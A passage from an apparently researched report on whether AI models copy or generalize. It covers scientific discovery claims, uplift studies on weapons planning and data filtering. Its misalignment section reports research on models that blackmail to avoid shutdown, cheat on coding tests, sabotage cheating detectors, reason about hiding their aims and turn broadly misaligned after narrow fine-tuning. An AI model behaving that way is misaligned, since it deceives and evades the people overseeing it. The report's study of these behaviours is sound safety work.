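On the mathematical problems, the researchers also took programs from the middle of a run and let a conventional optimizer adjust their numbers, using only 24 trials per program. This matched or beat the run's final score in 13 of 15 cases, so much of the later progress was tuning that needed no language model. The runs had only 100 steps each and did not include AlphaEvolve, so tuning may account for a different share of the progress behind AlphaEvolve's best results.

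Other methods can sometimes find the same results as AI systems. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, cites a study showing that a standard combinatorial search could find some of the supposedly new matrix methods from AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system that did not use a language model. Human work also contributes to the results. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), specialists spent many months refining the goals and constraints they gave AlphaEvolve before it produced valid solutions.

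### The co-scientist and the stolen tails

In Google's AI co-scientist, several agents built on Gemini propose hypotheses, criticize one another's proposals and rank them. The system has no automatic scorer. In 2024 the microbiologist José Penadés of Imperial College London tested it on a question whose answer his group had found but not yet published.

The question concerned phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell, or capsid, that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to certain bacteria and injects the DNA. Some pieces of bacterial DNA spread by travelling in phage capsids. One family, called cf-PICIs, makes its own capsids and needs only a phage's tail. Penadés's group had found nearly identical cf-PICIs in different species, which was puzzling because a phage's tail can usually attach to only a narrow range of bacteria.

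Much of the answer had already been published. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, had shown that cf-PICIs make everything except the tail. When the researchers disabled the phage's tail genes, the cf-PICI stopped spreading. They also found members of the family in distantly related bacteria, and suggested that the elements either had an exceptionally broad host range or were very old.

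The unpublished work explained how cf-PICIs crossed between species. He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) reported in *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* that bacteria release cf-PICI capsids without tails, and that these capsids then join loose tails from phages that infect other species. To test this, they mixed tailless capsids from one species with phage tails from another. The tail determined which species the hybrid particles could inject their DNA into.

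According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the co-scientist received the research question, an introduction and a list of references. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2026) calls this "minimal background information", but New Scientist's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* reported that it included the 2023 paper, whose title already stated that these elements steal phage tails to spread.

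Within two days, the system returned five ranked hypotheses. The first was that cf-PICIs reach more species by using the tails of many different phages. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer.

The system had added a short step, from stealing a tail to stealing tails from diverse phages. Penadés's group had originally missed this step because they thought a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. New Scientist suggested that the system may have succeeded because it overlooked this apparent restriction. The hypothesis, as Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) summarize it in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, matched the main conclusion but not every part of the mechanism. It left out the release of tailless capsids, which He and colleagues describe as a new biological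 entity.

Penadés said, "Everything was already published, but in different bits". He also said that other AI systems failed to find the answer, some even when given the paper that described it. The result rules out copying, since the answer was unpublished, but it fits the coverage claim and the no-new-ideas claim well. It is also a single case that Google chose to publicize. Some of the other four hypotheses led to new research in the group's laboratories. If one proves correct, it will be better evidence, because nobody knew the answer when the system proposed it.

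### Drugs and proteins in the laboratory

The co-scientist's work on liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, shows that a suggestion can be useful without being new. Researchers asked the system to look for treatments that act on chemical changes controlling gene activity. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the drugs it proposed were already well known to reduce fibrosis. But two of its three choices showed promise on miniature livers grown from human cells. Gary Peltz, the Stanford researcher who ran the tests, chose two drugs himself, and neither showed promise, although they had more published evidence supporting them.

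Two papers in *Nature* in May 2026 gave the fullest accounts so far of treatments suggested by AI. One covered the co-scientist, which, according to Clinical Laboratory International, proposed a compound called KIRA6 for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, without further human input. KIRA6 blocks part of a cell's response to stress, and it inhibited leukaemia cells in laboratory tests. The other paper described Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse that reads the literature, suggests experiments and analyses the results. To treat dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, Robin proposed helping cells in the retina clear away debris, and it picked out ripasudil, a glaucoma drug. People carried out the experiments, and ripasudil had the intended effect on cells.

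Both compounds already existed, so only the link to a disease was new. As Nature Asia notes, such treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistakenly treat a hypothesis that is ready to test as a broader discovery. That warning applies here because many compounds that work on cells in a dish fail in patients.

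OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks used a cycle closer to AlphaEvolve's, with a robotic laboratory as the scorer. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a jellyfish protein outside living cells, the laboratory tested them, and the results guided the next designs. The researchers chose this protein because its green glow gives a quick measure of success. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that after six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the protein had fallen by 40%. This improvement came from varying the ingredients of a known process, and a conventional optimizer might have found some of it.

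### Research ideas before and after testing

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited over 100 researchers who study language technology. Some wrote research proposals, and others reviewed these alongside proposals from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which were which. The team had put all the proposals into the same format and style. On a ten-point scale, reviewers gave the AI proposals an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. However, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the system generated on a topic were distinct.

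In a second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned proposals, each spending over 100 hours. New reviewers judged the resulting papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the AI ideas fell much more than those for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the AI's lead disappeared. The ideas had changed little, so the first reviewers' novelty ratings probably reflected how promising the proposals sounded as well as how original they were.

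Those reviewers were also not asked to search for earlier versions of each idea. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents, some of them produced with Si and colleagues' method. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work, and the researchers whose work was reused confirmed these cases. The documents did not credit their sources, and plagiarism software missed the borrowing because the wording was different.

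An idea can therefore seem new to a specialist and still be copied. These findings are good evidence that models sometimes present other people's methods as their own, but not that they always do. The experts did not find copying on that scale in the other 76% of documents, though most of those also resembled earlier work to some extent. Both groups tested models from 2024, and nobody has published a comparable study of current ones.

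### Millions of crystals

Claims of novelty can also fail for AI models that are not language models. GNoME, which Google DeepMind announced in 2023, is a neural network that predicts whether a crystal would be stable. DeepMind reported 2.2 million new crystal structures, including about 380,000 that it considered the most stable.

The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024. They found many slight variations on known compounds and thousands of entries containing scarce radioactive elements, and wrote that there was "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful all at once. They still expected some entries to be strikingly new.

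A related claim was that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley had made about 40 new materials with help from GNoME's predictions. Robert Palgrave of University College London and his colleagues concluded that none of them was new. In the predicted structures, each kind of atom had its own place in the crystal. In about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the laboratory had probably made a known compound in which different metals share the same places at random. Ordered and disordered structures can look much alike in the X-ray measurements that the laboratory used, so a known compound could be mistaken for a new one.

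### Why the evidence for novelty is weaker in science

The clearest new result in this section is AlphaEvolve's matrix method, which anyone can check because it is mathematical. The laboratory results are more useful than original. They are consistent with the claim that AI models produce no new ideas, but they count against the claim that models only copy. The co-scientist's hypothesis is hard to explain as a splice of stored phrases, because the system had to identify a published mechanism as a possible solution to a separate puzzle.

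The lack of a more original example is weak evidence that models cannot produce one. A model can test thousands of programs in a day, but a biological hypothesis may take years to confirm, and publication adds more time. The co-scientist's test on bacteria was in 2024, but the full *Nature* paper appeared only in May 2026. Laboratories have hardly had time to test ideas from the models that proved famous conjectures this autumn.

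## What each view predicts about dangerous capabilities

A model that can suggest a treatment or speed up an algorithm might also help someone make a weapon or break into a computer. How much danger it adds depends partly on what it can do with its training data, so the competing views lead to different predictions.

### Three sets of predictions

If models only reproduce their training data, they cannot provide dangerous knowledge that isn't already in that data, nearly all of which is public. On this view, researchers should measure the danger by comparing people who use a model with people who use a search engine, and developers should remove a dangerous ability by deleting the training text that teaches it.

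Both rules can fail if models generalize. A model might infer a deleted fact from related facts that remain, as Treutlein and colleagues' model identified Paris from distances. It might also find an attack that nobody has described, so no web search would return it.

A third position is that models could do great harm just by rearranging known material, because they make it faster, cheaper and easier to use. Suppose a criminal can afford to attack 100 companies and succeeds with 1% of them. If automation cuts the cost of each attack to a tenth, the same money pays for 1,000 attacks, and about ten succeed without any new method. This position predicts more attacks of familiar kinds and more help for people with little expertise.

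Even if AI models can't produce new ideas, they could still have dangerous capabilities. A program may contain a flaw that nobody has noticed but that is a type of mistake textbooks describe, so finding it doesn't require a new idea.

### People with and without a model

Researchers call the extra ability a model gives its user "uplift". The studies of 2024 found little uplift in biology. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 improved their accuracy at most slightly compared with the internet alone, a difference that could have been due to chance. RAND, a research organisation, assigned 15 teams to plan attacks with or without a model and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The models it tested dated from summer 2023, and a study with so few teams could easily have missed a moderate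 effect.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which took place in summer 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. All of them could search the internet, and 77 could also use leading models with the usual misuse filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

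The trial had too few successes to rule out a sizeable effect. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The people with models also tended to get further before failing. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models to test some readers' conclusion that the barrier was hands-on skill, which text cannot teach. In one task, 56 people in the model group appeared to have chosen the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%. The models had often given wrong advice on a choice that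 people could make entirely at a computer. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

Models already helped much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, and those with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The samples were small, and a few participants found some of the test questions online.

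A larger study from July 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues), found less uplift. The researchers asked 527 non-experts to write attack plans using either web search or an unreleased model. The plans covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and experts graded them without knowing which had been written with the model. To count as uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revisions of old ones. Only the improvement in radiological plans met this standard. The developer, Amazon, then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are only predictions of what would have worked.

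The null results fit the view that models only reproduce text, but they do not establish it, because a model that reasons badly could also produce them. Zhang and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with that view, since the novices without models could search the same web. It fits the third position well, because models may be better at finding and assembling scattered facts. A comparison with web search can distinguish that skill from reasoning only if the answers are unavailable online.

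### Deleting the dangerous text

Filtering experiments test the second rule directly. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, a program removed every document containing at least two entries from a list of terms linked to dangerous biology, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a second program let harmless documents back in during the last stage of training.

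The researchers tested the models on harmless knowledge closely related to biological weapons. Someone who always picked the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test would score 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and created a harder version that scored each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and filtering did not harm their other abilities.

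Anyone who downloads an open model can try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. That is less than 0.06% of the amount of text used to train them, so the result does not show that they would resist much more fine-tuning.

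Filtering failed when the researchers put the information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts, and the filtered models did well when they could read the abstract that contained the answer. An additional safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented the models from using the abstracts this way. But no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the answer.

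O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model adds little if it has to search for dangerous information, because a person could run the same search. This is reasonable for a single fact but less convincing for a long task, because Zhang and colleagues' novices did much worse with search alone.

### Working out what was deleted

Filtering can also show whether models infer missing knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping related biology. When they filtered individual tokens, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed instead, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

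The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, but it should have narrowed if larger models were increasingly able to work out medicine from biology. This is evidence against the idea that models can easily infer what was filtered out, but the models were tiny by current standards and had not been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. Much of medicine also consists of facts that nobody could deduce, such as a drug's brand name. Inference might work better in a subject where answers follow from general principles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

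A model can also appear to infer something that it actually learned from text a filter missed. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned basic French from phrases quoted in its English training documents. Researchers who find an ability that filtering was supposed to remove would have to rule out such fragments before concluding that the model inferred it.

Even a perfect filter has a theoretical limit. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) considers a model trained without any of the harmful examples *D*. If the remaining data are independent of those examples, the model's parameters Θ contain no information about them:

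I(*D*; Θ) = 0

But the remaining text can still teach skills that the harmful task needs, and the equation does not determine how quickly the model would learn that task later. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) shows how much that speed can vary. The researchers filtered out medical text and also repeatedly adjusted a model during pretraining to make it worse at predicting such text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, it then needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning as a model trained with filtering alone.

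According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it was still an open question in August whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data in practice. The fine-tuning experiments with code names and coins show that models can make this kind of inference, but only with harmless facts and not reliably. The UK's AI Security Institute has built a test of a related ability, described in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), in which agents try to recreate specialized biology software from limited public information. Some developers withhold details of such software to prevent misuse, but this would be less effective if agents could work out the missing details.

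### New flaws and familiar attacks

Computer security gives clearer evidence of discovery, because no training document can describe a flaw that nobody has found. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He said that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. These figures do not separate flaws found by AI from those found by people. Any flaw that a model finds first is evidence against the copying claim, but not against the no-new-ideas claim if it is a familiar type of mistake in a new place.

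Attacks took longer to increase. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported record numbers of fixes but no comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It found that AI made attackers faster, more persistent and able to operate on a larger scale, while cheap open models helped lower their costs. But it also said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

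The third position predicts this pattern, and NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that it will continue, with AI making attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

The attacks are weaker evidence about the limits of the models. Criminals have no reason to seek new methods while old ones work, and those using cheap open models are not using the most capable systems. The title of the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) suggests that the agency itself distinguishes between current attacks and what AI could do.

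### An attack on lattice cryptography

On 30 November, Anthropic published an attack previously unknown to cryptographers. In *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Otto (2026) reports that the company found it with unreleased Claude models. The attack concerns lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Governments and companies are adopting lattice cryptography because future quantum computers could break many older systems. The US standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them more efficient but may give attackers more to exploit.

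The attack needs a quantum computer, and for a fixed number of structured parts, its cost grows roughly as

*n*^(C log *n*)

where *n* is the size of each part and C is a constant. If C were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise the cost from 2^64 to 2^81 operations. A cost of 2^*n* would rise from 2^256 to 2^512. The new attack would therefore overtake an exponential one if *n* became large enough.

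A panel of cryptographers assessed the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). At the sizes in use, it is far slower than older attacks, which are themselves far from practical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the US standards. Those standards also keep *n* at 256 and increase security by adding more parts, so the slow growth of the attack's running time with *n* does not directly apply. The panel advised organisations to keep adopting the new systems, but it expects the attack to improve soon and wants standards based on a wider range of mathematics.

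The result contradicts the prediction that models cannot go beyond published attacks, although it poses no practical danger today. The same research also helped defenders, because it found no better attack on lattices without the extra structure and some of its proofs strengthened the theory behind those lattices.

### The Riemann proof as a warning

Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, argued that the methods behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should also "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". He included the work of making better AI, which could speed up progress in every other field.

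Yudkowsky compared the proof to a company's announcement that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the uranium would not be immediately dangerous, but the same process could enrich it further. The comparison is apt in one respect, because most of the work of reaching weapons grade is done by 15%. But it relies on the assumption that getting from mathematics to dangerous fields mostly takes more of the same process.

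Cryptography supports his view. The lattice results appeared ten days after the Riemann proof, in a field where proof is also the test of success. The panel also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that do not need a quantum computer. These attacks rely on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles must take to solve. So a result in pure theory had already led to new attacks, though not practical ones. Software is similar because an attacker can quickly check whether a suspected flaw can be exploited.

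Biology fits his argument less well, because laboratory tests are too slow to give a model millions of scored attempts to learn from. Marcus's point that other fields have nothing like Lean also applies to biology. The views differ mainly on how many dangerous tasks have fast, reliable tests, or could have them if simulations and robotic laboratories improve.

Forecasts may give little warning of which field is next. Before the announcement, someone asked Claude how likely such an effort was to succeed within 40 days, and Claude answered 0.05%.

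### Predictions and outcomes

| View | Prediction | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Models only reproduce | A model adds nothing to web search | Consistent with the small studies of 2024; false for computer-based biology tasks; uncertain in the laboratory |
| Models only reproduce | Deleting the text removes the ability | Largely true of small models; false when the prompt supplies the information |
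| Models only reproduce | Models find no unpublished attacks | False: a model found a new attack on structured lattices |
| Models generalize | Models can infer deleted facts | True of some harmless facts; not established for dangerous knowledge |
| Models generalize | Models find attacks that nobody has described | True in theoretical cryptography; not seen in the attacks of autumn 2026 |
| Rearranging is dangerous enough | Familiar attacks become faster, cheaper and more common | True of cyberattacks since September 2026 |
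| Rearranging is dangerous enough | Novices can do more of what experts do | True of computer-based biology tasks; little evidence of it in the laboratory with models from 2025 |

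## What each view predicts about misalignment

A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. In one test with a fictional scenario, a model handling a company's emails learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models have threatened to expose him. This is an example of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend.

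If models only reproduce their training data, misaligned behaviour is imitation. The web contains many stories about machines that turn on people, and a model given a similar scene would continue it as those stories do. Misaligned behaviour should then become more common when developers add such stories to the training data and disappear when they remove them.

If models generalize, training on one narrow task could change how they behave everywhere, and someone who read every training example might find no sign of this change. Reinforcement learning could also teach misconduct directly, by rewarding models when they cheat. It has already taught models shortcuts that were absent from their pretraining data.

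### Changing the texts about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the imitation view by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary text. For the second, the researchers removed documents about AI and sinister machines, about 9% of the total. For the other two, they added machine-written documents about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the text. The AI systems misbehaved in one model's added documents and resisted the temptation to misbehave in the other's.

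They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with a good option and a bad one. In one scenario, the model could make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
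| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

What a model reads about AI affects its choices, as the imitation view predicts. But removing the documents did not stop the models from misbehaving, and the added stories of misbehaviour had no effect on scenarios they did not cover. Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model may have had no firm expectation about how an AI behaves. The 6% is the most impressive figure because no added document described the scenarios used to measure it, so the model had learned something more general than the right answers.

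Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples. The model given bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one, which we would not expect if models simply imitated their training data. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may help later training correct it.

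The effect was weaker in a larger test. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described training a model similar to o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, on 340 million tokens of the same documents, then using reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding. Whether the documents were good or bad still made a small difference on Tice and colleagues' scenarios, but it made no consistent difference on more realistic tests, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent. On some chat tests, both kinds of document improved behaviour compared with training on neither. OpenAI suggests that documents about AI misconduct may simply make the subject more prominent to the model.

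The amount of text may partly explain the weaker result, although Tice and colleagues had produced large effects with 500 million tokens added late in training. Their scenarios were also much simpler than real work, and they could not afford to repeat each pretraining run.

### Teaching Claude to resist blackmail

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail, and reached a conclusion closer to the imitation view. They considered three explanations: safety training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, other training had generalized badly, or safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats and had not covered situations in which the model uses tools and acts by itself. They think the third is mostly right. In this explanation, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect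 of an AI in a dramatic story.

One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Another comes from training a model on fiction about admirable AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

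This does not prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, because good examples might reduce misconduct whatever its cause. Other results in the same study are hard to explain by imitation alone. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3%.

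The researchers also tried a quite different set of examples, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct about as much as 85 million tokens of the close imitations with reasons, which had brought it down to about 1%. If the model had merely copied the nearest example, the close imitations should have had a clear advantage. The quality of the advice also mattered a great deal. The misconduct rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

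### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Bad conduct can spread from narrow examples too. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw. According to Nature Asia, the resulting model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. One such answer was that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

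They also ran two controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts. The effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when it was insecure but the request made clear that it was for teaching. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to produce the effect, which also depended on what the examples implied about an assistant that would write such code.

The effect does not depend on code. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. After training on good advice in the same fields, no model gave more than one misaligned answer in 240. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with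 eight kinds of bad advice. One model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

A defender of the imitation view could point out that pretraining text is full of villains who talk like this. That may explain where the words came from, but not why training on bad car advice would lead a model to use them.

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model they had fine-tuned to use outdated names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, even naming the telegraph as a major recent invention. They trained another model on 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a love of Wagner's music. No single fact was harmful or identified him, but the model took on his character and gave misaligned answers.

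A third experiment used the *Terminator* films. The researchers trained a model on the kindly goals of the machine in the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's machine. The model combined its new training with information about the films from its earlier training, much as earlier models had inferred that City 50337 was Paris. The fine-tuning examples contained no murderous goal, so nobody could have found and removed one by inspecting them alone.

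### Preferences hidden in numbers

Training data can also pass on a trait without mentioning anything related to it, which Alex Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning in July 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. After removing anything except numbers, they fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the lists, and the student often acquired the trait. A teacher with emergent misalignment could pass on some of its misconduct this way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

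Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small change **d**. If J records how sensitive the outputs are to each parameter, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J**d**. One small training step towards those outputs, with step size η, changes the student's parameters by

**s** = η JᵀJ**d**

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

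**s** · **d** = η |J**d**|² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, so the step never takes the student in the opposite direction from the teacher, whatever the training examples are about. The argument works only if the two models start out almost identical, and it does not guarantee that any particular trait will carry over.

In practice the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 10,000 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When asked about its favourite animal, the student mentioned wolves up to 50% of the time, compared with 9% before training. But reaching that rate required the same background instructions in training and testing. When the test instructions called the model ChatGPT instead of Qwen, the rate fell to about 20%.

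The effect also depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small add-on to the model. It was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues could not check how OpenAI fine-tunes them. Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to spread misconduct widely by accident, but it still shows that developers cannot always find the source of a trait by reading the training data.

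### Learning to cheat for reward

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported an experiment on how reward can lead to misconduct. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as ending a program early so that it appeared to have passed its tests. They gave it this information either in extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training, and it learned to cheat.

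The model also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, in half of its answers it reasoned about hiding its true aims. In 12% of attempts at another task, it sabotaged code meant to help detect cheating. Safety training on ordinary chats improved its behaviour in chats but not in tasks where it acted as an agent. One of the best remedies was telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared.

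The spread from cheating to sabotage supports the generalization view. The experiment is weaker evidence that reward can create a habit the model didn't learn from any document, because the researchers had described the cheats beforehand. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a milder effect. Their model, which cheated on real coding tasks, became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

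In another experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for giving wrong answers in one field, and the model became broadly misaligned. A reward is only a number and contains no description of a malicious character, so the training probably drew on something the model already represented.

Better training text may not be enough to prevent such habits. Kutasov and colleagues say they would not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that encourage it.

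### Characters learned in pretraining

An intermediate account explains many of these results. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the company describes models as learning different "personas", or types of people, from text. Fine-tuning then changes which of these characters the model plays. If *c* stands for a character, the probability of an answer is

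P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | *c*, prompt) × P(*c* | prompt)

Suppose a malicious character would hide a flaw in its code 90% of the time and a helpful one 1% of the time. Each flawed example then multiplies the odds in favour of the malicious character by 90. If those odds start at one to a million, four examples raise them to about 66 to 1. Real fine-tuning is slower and does not calculate odds this way, but this illustration shows why training on flawed code could affect a model's opinions about humanity. It also explains the result of the teaching control. A helpful character would write flawed code for a lesson too, so those examples do not shift the odds.

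Wang and colleagues found internal features that fit this account. They separated GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after training on bad advice. Ten of these strongly controlled misaligned behavior, including one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model give misaligned responses, and weakening it reduced such responses in the misaligned models. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the chains of thought of some misaligned o3-mini models.

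Vetter and colleagues found similar features in all four of their models. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Only a fifth of the features they selected had such an effect, but randomly chosen ones almost never did. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that fine-tuning also weakens some features, and that restoring them can bring back good behaviour.

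Only the view that fine-tuning selects a character predicts that traits will spread together when they go together in the people and fictional characters described in the training data. Imitation alone gives no reason to expect a model trained on bad car advice to suggest robbing a bank, and generalization alone does not predict which kinds of conduct will spread together. If fine-tuning selects a character, very different kinds of bad advice should also activate the same features, as they did. Recovery should be quick, because the helpful character is still there. Wang and colleagues eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code with only 200 good examples.

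Two results fit this view less well. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers based on them did. A character in a story may have little effect until the training examples present it as the assistant, but the machine-written style could also explain the difference. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on text about well-behaved AI did not protect models from emergent misalignment, so providing better characters was not enough to stop fine-tuning from selecting a bad one. The features also don't show whether fine-tuning brings out one bad character or makes all of the characters somewhat worse.

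### Good conduct must generalize too

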